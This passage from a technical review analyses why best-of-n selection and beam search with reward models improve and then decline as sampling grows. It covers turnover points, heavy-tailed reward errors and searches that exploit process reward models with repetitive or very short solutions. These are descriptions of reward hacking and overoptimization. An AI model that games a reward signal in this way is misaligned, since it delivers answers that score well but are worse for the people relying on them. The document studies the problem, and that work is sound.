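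Choi and colleagues tested their two-term formula on existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. In most of the tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' scores as true quality. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the remaining 70%. The predictions were more accurate with both terms than with the square-root term alone, so the ratings support a correction to the square-root rise. But the tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 reaches 0.19, so they cover only the beginning of the curve, well before any of the peaks described above.

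## How do reward-model size and training data move the turnover point?

In chat experiments, larger reward models raise the peak and move it to a larger n. More training data also helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. A larger policy starts at a higher level but hardly moves the peak. There is much less evidence from mathematics.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. They fitted the formula α√KL − β·KL to the gold scores for each proxy. Each coefficient changed smoothly, by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in parameters. The coefficient β, which determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce quality, fell as the proxies grew.

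The peak has a height of α²/(4β) and lies at a KL divergence of (α/(2β))², so a smaller β makes it higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. The numbers below are invented, and α stays at 1 to isolate the effect of β.

| Proxy parameters | β | Height of peak | KL divergence at peak | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.04 | 20 |
| 30 million | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.78 | 43 |
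| 300 million | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 147 |
| 3 billion | 0.20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1,400 |

From the smallest proxy to the largest, the height of the peak grows by 75%, while the best n grows about seventyfold. (Gao and colleagues also plotted the predicted peak scores, but the caption gives their formula as α/(2β). That is the position of the peak on the √KL axis, not its height.)

With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could hold it constant and describe the whole effect of size through β. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also compared two sizes under reinforcement learning, repeating the training over several rounds, and reported that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than models with 70 million.

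The logarithmic trend has limits at both ends. Gao and colleagues excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they predicted preferences little better than chance and did not fit the trend. For larger proxies, β cannot keep falling by equal steps indefinitely, because it would eventually reach zero, and quality would then never decline. The largest proxy also had half as many parameters as the gold model and the same GPT-3 architecture. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger proxies resembling the gold model, which would help less when people judge the outputs.

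### More training data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, mostly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with data size than with proxy size.

Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Their validation loss, which is lower when a reward model predicts held-out preferences better, stayed close to 0.693, the loss of a model that always gives both answers a 50% chance. Past that threshold, all the proxies improved, the larger ones generally faster. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the setup.

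A small training set also means few training steps, but the researchers found that the problem was too few distinct comparisons rather than too few steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as the four passes, gave 0.655. The extra passes over the 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score at all.

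Cobbe and colleagues found a similar threshold in mathematics. With few training problems, using a verifier to choose among 100 solutions was no better than taking a single solution from a fine-tuned model. They suggest that a verifier with little data memorizes the correct answers before it learns to recognize sound reasoning. In contrast to Gao and colleagues' result, verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems to become useful than verifiers with 6 billion. But each policy was as large as its verifier, so the larger policy may have contributed to the difference.

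In a later chat experiment, gold scores peaked early when the proxies had little training data, and declined beyond n = 32. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, trained proxies with 1 billion parameters on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The gold model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on all 9,600 examples. The average rank correlation between proxy and gold scores, which is 1 when both models rank the answers in the same order, was 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 respectively. The proxies' training examples were a subset of the gold model's, so the two may share errors.

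Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, which would let developers compare a larger model with a larger dataset without running best-of-n. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 for many combinations of model size and data, and they describe the support for this idea as weak. Their test also used a single value of n, and two proxies can have the same gold score at n = 1,000 while one is still improving and the other is past its peak.

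### A larger policy

To test whether a larger policy finds the reward model's errors sooner, Gao and colleagues used the same 12-million-parameter proxy with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection. Under the usual formula, the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, so the best n was nearly the same too. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar, so the proxy overrated the selected answers by about the same amount for both policies.

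One possible explanation from Gao and colleagues is that a larger policy is simply better at imitating the human demonstrations used to fine-tune it. They tested only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 family and fine-tuned in the same way. Unrelated policies may still differ, as the Llama and Qwen results with the same Skywork reward model suggested.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a large policy with a small verifier beats a small policy with a large verifier. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because the two experiments measured different things. Cobbe and colleagues compared final accuracy, generally with 100 solutions per problem, well before the decline they saw after 400. A larger policy can raise accuracy at every number of samples without changing the number at which accuracy peaks.

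### How much can more data help?

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the gain that any selection method can achieve with a given amount of preference data. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the original policy that the method may use. The attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Either the KL budget or the number of comparisons in the training data limits the gain, whichever allows less. With plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of the KL budget, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve. When the KL budget is large, the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

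The proof uses a simplified model of a chat task. There is a large collection of possible responses, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p, so p describes how often data collected for one prompt is useful for another. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowing their quality or the prompt that will come later. The average gain is then at most

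σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof of this limit has two parts. One covers the KL budget and gives σ√(2K), the limit from the previous section, which applies even to a perfect reward model.

The other part covers the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives average quality. Any gain must come from responses that appear in the comparisons and also suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Replacing m with 1 + 2pM, where the 1 allows for falling back on an average answer, gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

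Aouad and colleagues also show that a selection method can come close to this limit. The method takes about √(2M) responses (774 when M = 300,000) and has annotators compare every pair, using at most M comparisons. If the labels contain no errors, the comparisons give the complete ranking; if the labels are noisy, the method ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won, and the errors average out as the dataset grows. It then draws a random group of about e^K suitable responses from those ranked and returns the best one, which keeps the KL divergence within K.

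This method's guaranteed gain depends on log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so the guarantee and the limit differ by a factor of at most about √2 for large datasets and budgets.

Based on this result, Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so the limit stops rising when n is roughly 2e·p·M. The same calculation with the guarantee gives an n of roughly e·p·√(2M). The useful n therefore grows at most polynomially with the data, and ten times as many comparisons support about 3 to 10 times as many samples.

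The gain grows far more slowly. If p = 0.01, using 500 times as much data (raising M from 600 to 300,000) less than doubles the data limit, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

### Why the limit does not predict a fall

The theorem's bound on the attainable gain levels off as K grows, which alone predicts a plateau rather than a fall. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, each response's proxy score equals its expected true quality given the comparisons. Proxy and true gains are then equal on average, so a larger budget cannot make the best available policy worse. Quality falls only if selection exploits errors in the reward model's scores.

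A different theorem, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, accounts for the harm such errors can cause. Its upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy contains the term √(n·ε²), where ε² measures the reward model's squared error. This term grows without bound as n increases, and halving ε allows four times as many samples before it reaches the same size. Because the theorem covers unfavorable cases, it shows how much damage errors could do but does not predict the turnover point of a typical reward model.

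### Testing the square-root law

Aouad and colleagues tested their law in the experiment from the previous section, where they recorded each proxy's peak gold score. To train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The gold model labeled all 300,000 pairs.

They then fitted curves to the peak scores of ten versions of each proxy, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in √(log M) also explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting.

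The evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in log M, without the root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy. When noise changed about a third of the labels, this line fitted slightly better than the square-root law, explaining 95.4% of the variation against 95.1%. Statistical tests did favor the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 over the experiment, and its square root is almost a straight line over that range. The experiment clearly shows strongly diminishing returns, but it does not establish their exact form.

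Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The fits also describe the height of the peak but not its position, so the rule that the best n grows polynomially with the data remains a theoretical prediction.

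### Evidence from mathematics

No published study appears to have repeated Gao and colleagues' size sweep in mathematics by training reward models of several sizes on the same data and measuring accuracy past its peak. The closest recent result is in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which compares verifiers of three sizes on MATH-500 and on problems from the 2023 Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. Each verifier is a language model that checks a solution over several rounds and can run Python code to test calculations. Its score is the probability it gives to the verdict that the solution is correct.

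| Verifier parameters | Benchmark | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | MATH-500 | 59.8% | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| 1.7 billion | MATH-500 | 64.8% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| 4 billion | MATH-500 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Gaokao | 43.9% | 44.9% | 43.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Gaokao | 46.5% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | Gaokao | 54.5% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Accuracy with the smallest verifier peaked at n = 64 on both benchmarks, while accuracy with the largest was still rising at n = 128. This is consistent with larger verifiers turning over later, but the evidence is weak. The smallest verifier's decline on MATH-500 was five problems out of 500. Zhang and colleagues also describe this as a comparison without special training, but the figures for the largest verifier are identical to those they report elsewhere for their trained model, so training may explain part of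 its advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also tested existing reward models on the same candidate solutions, and model size did not predict whether accuracy rose or fell as n increased. Between n = 32 and n = 128 on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.4% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 88.4% to 86.3% with a 34-billion-parameter one, but stayed at about 87.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. On the Gaokao problems, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 54.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but fell from 43.1% to 39.3% with Math-Shepherd, although both are process reward models with 7 billion parameters. These models differ in their training data and methods, which evidently can matter more than size.

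A much larger process reward model can be worth the extra computation even when accuracy does not fall with either model. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared process reward models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems in 14 languages. The larger model gave better results for a similar total amount of computation, even though it left less for generating candidates. Average accuracy rose steadily with the compute budget, so the experiment did not reach a turnover point.

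Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, relate the turnover point to the scores themselves. Suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect solutions to a problem each follow a bell curve. Correct solutions have the higher average, but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation. The highest-scoring incorrect solution then catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at approximately

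n = e^(g²/(2s²)),

where g is the difference between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If g = 2 and s = 0.5, this happens at about n = 3,000. If g is only 1.5, it happens at about n = 90. A modest loss in the reward model's ability to separate right from wrong can therefore bring the turnover much closer.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 solutions per problem with six reward models, including Skywork models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters built on the Qwen3 family. Correct solutions scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. The main exception was the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, so the conditions for results to worsen did not become steadily rarer as the models grew.

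## Why can taking the highest-scoring answer make results worse?

Best-of-n makes results worse when the answers a reward model scores highest are worse than those it scores slightly lower. As n grows, the selected answer comes from a smaller and smaller group at the top of the ranking. A reward model can rank most answers well and still score that group inaccurately.

### Quality at each position in the ranking

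Imagine ordering all the answers a policy could give to a prompt by their proxy scores. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at position u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. In mathematics, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, Q(u) is the share of answers at that position that are correct. Gui and colleagues start from a known formula for V(n), the average true quality of the answers that best-of-n selects:

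V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

An answer at position u is selected if the other n − 1 samples all rank below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples can be the selected one, so the selected answer's position has density n·u^(n−1), the same density that gave the KL formula. V(n) is the average of Q under this density.

With one sample, the density is flat and V(1) is the policy's average quality. With 64 samples, half of the selected answers come from the top 1.1% of the ranking. As n grows, V(n) approaches Q at the top of the ranking. The formula covers a single selection among finished answers. But beam search selects repeatedly, so errors can also build up from step to step.

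Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or making any other change that preserves the order, leaves its choices unchanged. Such changes can affect weighted best-of-n, which adds scores together, and reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a reward model that ordered every pair of answers correctly and shrank the differences between its scores without changing the order. A policy trained on these scores improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models. Best-of-n would select the same answers with the shrunken scores as with the original ones, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

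Best-of-n can keep improving as n grows even if the reward model misorders many pairs of answers. As long as higher-scoring answers are at least as good on average, the expected quality of the selected answer never falls.

### A reward model with a bad top 1%

Suppose that 40% of the answers in the lower half of the ranking are correct. From the median to the 99th percentile 80% are correct, but in the top 1% only 10% are. The winner lies in the lower half with probability 0.5^n and below the 99th percentile with probability 0.99^n. Weighting the three levels of accuracy by these probabilities gives

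V(n) = 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.99^n − 0.4 · 0.5^n.

| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.3% | 68.6% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 46.8% | 15.3% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 5. From n = 35 onward, best-of-n is less accurate than a single sample.

A common test of reward models measures how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, and it would hardly detect this flaw. This reward model would rank 69.3% of such pairs correctly. If its highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct as often as those scored just below them, it would rank 70.8% correctly, and best-of-256 would pick a correct answer 80% of the time instead of 15.3%.

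### Why V can fall only if Q falls

An additional sample changes the result only if it beats the best answer so far. For any position u, the selected answer moves from below u to above it if the first n samples all rank below u and the new one ranks above. This has probability u^n·(1 − u). Multiplying each change in Q by this probability and adding up gives the gain from one more sample:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n (1 − u) dQ(u).

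The weight u^n(1 − u) is a probability and so is never negative, which means an additional sample can lower V only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the effect of a 100th sample on V depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls around the 99th percentile.

Gui and colleagues also prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, increasing n shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once an additional sample stops helping, later ones won't help either.

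The same rule holds exactly for a finite pool of answers. From lowest to highest score, the six solutions to the problem about Jeff and Brad were three wrong, two right and one wrong. Quality rises once and then falls once along this list, as does accuracy as n grows. The reverse is not guaranteed, because a small dip in the middle of the ranking may average out and not appear in V.

### When errors are random

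In the simplest model of an imperfect reward model, each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error independent of that quality. Gao and colleagues discuss this case as "regressional" Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same variance, an answer that scores one point higher is on average only half a point better, and the other half point is error.

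*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this overestimation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. But overestimation alone doesn't make results worse, because in the bell-curve example the selected answer keeps getting better as n grows, even as it becomes more overrated.

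Whether quality eventually falls depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. A correct answer scores 1 plus a random error, and a wrong one scores 0 plus a random error. An answer that scores 5 is either correct with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. The faster errors become rare as they grow, the more likely the answer is to be correct.

The table gives the share of correct answers at several scores for three kinds of error. The Gaussian error has a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace error has a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

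| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

**Gaussian errors** become rarer at an accelerating rate as they grow. An error of 5 is about 90 times less likely than an error of 4, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. V(n) keeps rising toward the best possible quality, but slowly. For a typical continuous measure of quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n).

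**Laplace errors** become 2.7 times rarer with each additional point. Above a score of 1, a higher score is no further evidence of correctness, so V(n) levels off.

With **heavy-tailed errors**, the probability of an error falls more and more slowly as its size increases. An error of 10 is only about a third less likely than an error of 9, so an extreme score is weak evidence of a good answer. Q rises at first and then falls back toward the policy's average of 50%. Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy in this case peaks at n = 11. Their results imply that it then falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000.

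Gui and colleagues also identify which errors cannot make Q fall, whatever the distribution of true quality. They are those for which the logarithm of the probability density, plotted against the error, never bends upward. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet this condition. If the curve bends upward anywhere, Q falls for at least some tasks with two levels of quality.

To test these predictions, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each combination of error type and correlation between score and quality. V rose throughout with Gaussian errors and showed no clear fall with Laplace errors. With Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, V fell at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512. The theory predicts an eventual decline in this case too, but the tail is so close to Gaussian that the decline starts at a much larger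 n.

A higher correlation delayed the decline in true quality but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best n from 12 to 32. The drop between the peak and n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality.

Even a very small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to make results worse as the sample grows. Suppose a reward model makes Gaussian errors on 9,999 answers in 10,000 and heavy-tailed errors on the rest. In a large enough sample, almost all of the highest scores will come from the heavy-tailed group. If that group is smaller, the same thing happens at a larger sample size.

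Heavy-tailed errors can cause a related problem in reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalize a policy for its KL divergence from the original policy, to keep it from exploiting the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high average proxy scores at a small KL divergence without being any better than the original. A policy can do this by giving slightly more probability to rare answers with enormous scores. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality.

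In all three cases of independent error, V(n) at very large n stays at or above the quality of a random answer. So if selection keeps doing worse than a random answer as n grows, the errors must depend on the answers.

### When bad answers get more variable scores

Gaussian errors can also make results worse if they are larger for bad answers. The formula from Yano and colleagues in the previous section describes such a case, and the calibration curve shows the effect more clearly. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and that scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones.

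| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 78% | 88% | 81% | 60% | 23% | 3% |

Up to a score of about 4, a higher score makes an answer more likely to be correct, because correct answers score higher on average. At 6, correct and incorrect answers are each four standard deviations above their own average. A score of 8 is six standard deviations above the average for correct answers but only 5.3 above the average for incorrect ones, so an incorrect answer is far more likely to score that high.

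For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the density falls roughly as s²/(2σ²) at a high score s. A difference between the two averages adds only a term proportional to s, so at high enough scores the difference in spread outweighs it. In this example, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches zero as n grows, compared with 50% for random choice.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When Gaussian errors vary in size with true quality, V(n) approaches the quality level where the errors are largest. Best-of-n therefore eventually selects the worst answers if their errors are largest, but approaches the best possible result if the best answers have the largest errors.

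In their simulations, V could start to fall early. When errors were larger for bad answers, V fell in four of six settings, after peaking at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations of true quality. Because no answer was more than 1.73 standard deviations above average, a drop that large left best-of-n worse than random choice.

In the setting where V peaked at n = 32, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. At the two highest correlations, V did not fall as n increased to 512. When the errors were larger for good answers, V was highest at n = 512 in all six settings.

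This explanation is plausible for actual reward models, since Yano and colleagues found that incorrect solutions often had more variable scores than correct ones. Unlike the heavy-tailed case, it does not require extremely large errors. Predicting what will happen at large n requires comparing how often correct and incorrect answers reach the same high score. The overall distribution of scores is not enough, because it does not show which of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

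### How many times can the curve turn?

The measured curves usually have one peak, and Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. For any bounded measure of true quality, the theorem states that the best-of-n curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The curve can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking".

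The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose Q is 0.4 in the lower half of the ranking, 0.8 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0.3 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 0.9 in the top 0.1%.

| n | 1 | 3 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

V rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a rule about how often a function can change sign, but the rule requires a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with n. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem with a condition on Q. If Q has a single peak, V must have one too, possibly at n = 1.

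Khalaf and colleagues also showed quality rising and then falling as n grew, using 60,000 answers to one prompt. They set true quality equal to the proxy score for most answers, but made it fall as the score rose within a chosen top percentage. Because they built in this flaw, the experiment illustrates the mathematics but doesn't show how often actual reward models have it.

An average over many prompts can have more than one peak even if each prompt has only one, for instance when some prompts peak at a small n and others at a much larger one. A single peak in a benchmark's average does not mean that the same n is best for every prompt.

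### A reward model that is accurate on average

Developers often measure a reward model's error on ordinary answers from the policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* examines how much protection a small average error gives. It measures this error as ε², the average squared difference between proxy score and true quality over the policy's own answers.

The paper compares best-of-n with a better policy that could, for example, give only correct answers. Its results depend on the "coverage" coefficient C, which is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the original one, averaged over the better policy's answers. This differs from the other use of "coverage", which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. If the original policy is right 10% of the time and the better policy gives only the same correct answers in the same proportions,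 each is ten times as likely under the better policy, so C is 10. A larger C means that good answers are harder to find.

When quality lies between 0 and 1 and n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most roughly

C/n + √(n·ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second is the term from the previous section that grows with n as selection finds more of the reward model's errors.

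A matching lower bound proves that this growth can happen. For a given n and error level, some combination of policy, reward model and true quality makes best-of-n fall short by about √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

A small average error can do a lot of harm if it is concentrated in a few answers. Suppose the reward model's average squared error, ε², is 0.0001. The model might be off by 0.01 on every answer, which would rarely matter. Or it might score 9,999 answers in 10,000 exactly and give the remaining one, which is worthless, a perfect score of 1. Best-of-10,000 would draw at least one such answer 63% of the time, and would then return a worthless answer if nothing else scored as high.

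With n = 100, the same ε² allows an error of 0.1 on 1% of answers. In general, if the errors are concentrated on about 1 in n answers, each error can be as large as √(n·ε²), which gives the formula.

The lower bound shows that a small average error cannot guarantee good results at large n. It describes a worst case, and the worst-case reward model can be different for each n, so a particular reward model with some average error need not eventually make best-of-n worse. For example, independent Gaussian errors have a positive ε², but quality keeps rising as n grows.

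The paper also proves that, in the worst case, best-of-n falls short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, while the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to ε. If ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. For tasks with right or wrong answers, where the ideal policy can raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

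### Untypical answers and surface features

The mathematical results explain how errors near the top of the ranking affect best-of-n, but not why a reward model makes those errors. One possible reason is that selection favors answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in its training data, a reward model might learn to favor length and then overrate answers so long that the extra text no longer helps.

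Gao and colleagues use length as an example of this problem, which they call "extremal" Goodhart. They consider it the main cause of the fall in quality in their experiments, partly because quality would keep rising if the errors were simple Gaussian noise. But ruling out Gaussian noise is not enough to show that untypical answers are responsible, because heavy-tailed errors, or more variable scores for bad answers, could also cause a fall.

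The two explanations can both be true. If a reward model has learned to give higher scores for a surface feature that some wrong answers have, those answers will get unusually high scores, and the distribution of wrong answers' scores will have a heavier upper tail. The calibration curve would look the same whether a learned bias or random error had produced that tail, so telling them apart requires looking at the answers.

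For programming tasks, where some reward models had bad tails, Gui and colleagues compared incorrect programs in the top eighth of the ranking with other incorrect programs. The high-scoring ones were typically about 13% longer, and the share with explanatory text outside the code was about 13 percentage points higher. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python, but less likely to contain examples or test assertions. This suggests that the reward models overrated wrong programs that looked polished. However, the comparison doesn't show that these features caused the high scores, since they may accompany something else that the reward models scored highly.

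Length doesn't explain every failure. In the MATH-500 test where Gui and colleagues left out the question, accuracy with the Tulu model peaked very early. The answers in its top 1% were slightly shorter than the rest, less likely to put the final answer in the expected box, and correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. With the question included, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average, and more of them had a boxed answer.

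When the question was left out, the failure also affected far more than a few extreme answers. The best n was about 3, which places the downturn in Q near the 75th percentile. A reward model that handles an unfamiliar kind of input badly is a better explanation for this than rare, random errors.

Researchers could test whether a reward model favors explanatory text by adding it to wrong programs, leaving the code unchanged, and scoring them again. The scores would consistently rise if the model had learned to reward such text, but would not consistently rise or fall if its errors were unrelated to the text.

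Another test would be to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Errors that arise by chance in training should differ between the models, while errors that come from patterns in the data should recur. A shared architecture could also make errors recur, so it would help to vary the architecture.

A third test is to add the overrated answers to the training data, correctly labeled, and see whether the reward model stops overrating similar new ones. It should improve if its errors follow a pattern it can learn, but not if they are pure noise. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on convincing wrong solutions and got better results, which suggests that at least some errors are learnable, although the model's training also differed in other ways.

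## Does beam or tree search turn over sooner than best-of-n?

Beam search usually stops helping at a smaller budget than best-of-n. It often does better when the budget is small, but its lead shrinks as the budget grows, and with a weak process reward model (PRM) its accuracy can fall steeply. With the best recent PRMs, accuracy was still rising at the largest budgets tested. Few studies have run both methods with the same reward model until both declined, so the difference between their turnover points is hard to quantify.

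### Small selections add up

Best-of-n selects once, among finished answers, while beam search selects at every step. In a simple case, the policy writes four versions of each step, the PRM picks one, and a solution has ten steps. Each choice is a best-of-4 selection, which moves the distribution by log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats. The KL divergences of successive steps add up, so the ten choices come to about 6.4 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 complete solutions to move that far, but this search writes only about as much text as four solutions. The calculation shows how a search that generates little text can already be a strong optimizer, although KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing different methods.

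Beam search is also more likely to select overrated steps. Suppose 1% of the possible next steps are wrong but score higher than any sound step. Without selection, 10% of ten-step solutions contain such a step. If the PRM picks the best of four candidates at each step, the share rises to 33%, and with 16 candidates it rises to 80%. Beam search selects each step before the later ones are written, whereas best-of-n scores the finished solution, where later steps may make the mistake obvious.

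### Equal budgets on MATH

Snell and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of search algorithms in 2024. They tested it on MATH-500 with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now several generations old, as the policy. They trained their PRM on labels generated automatically from repeated continuations.

Each algorithm had the same budget of up to 256 complete sampled answers. Best-of-n and beam search with N candidates use N of these. Lookahead search uses N × (k + 1), where k is the number of extra steps the policy generates before the PRM scores the current one. With k = 3, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates.

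Beam search clearly outperformed weighted best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as budgets grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Overall, beam search was mostly falling behind best-of-n rather than losing accuracy itself. Its accuracy did decline on the easier problems, as the next section discusses.

Lookahead search generally did worst for a given amount of compute. This is surprising, because the PRM's score for each step is based on more of the solution and should be more accurate. Snell and colleagues suggest that the extra steps use up the compute budget and that a stronger search exploits more of the PRM's errors, but their comparison does not separate these two effects. Comparing the searches with equal numbers of candidates would help. If lookahead search did worse than beam search when both had 64 candidates, the extra compute it uses could not be the reason.

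### What the search exploited

Some solutions the search selected ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues see both as signs that the search was exploiting the PRM.

The repetition may have arisen because only the last step's score counted, so each additional closing step gave the search another chance at a high final score. Very short solutions may have scored well because they had fewer steps in which the PRM could find a mistake. However, a repetitive ending does not make an answer wrong, and Snell and colleagues do not report how much of the lost accuracy these outputs account for.

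Snell and colleagues had an even worse result with an earlier PRM trained on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. Even best-of-n could easily exploit it. Snell and colleagues suspect that the labels were a poor match because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions and PaLM 2 wrote the new ones. When Lightman and colleagues used their own PRM to choose among solutions from a GPT-4 policy, results kept improving up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Step labels that support a very large search with one policy may therefore be of little use with another.

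### Search that discards good solutions

Yu, Li and Wang compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling. On GSM8K, as described earlier, beam search with a PRM started ahead and then fell behind. This happened with both policies they tested, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and also on MATH.

They also tried a second verifier, an outcome-supervised value model, which is trained only on final answers and estimates the probability that a partial solution will end correctly. On MATH, search with the value model beat repeated sampling at one solution per problem, but repeated sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. With the PRM, repeated sampling led by nearly 30 points on MATH at 32 solutions.

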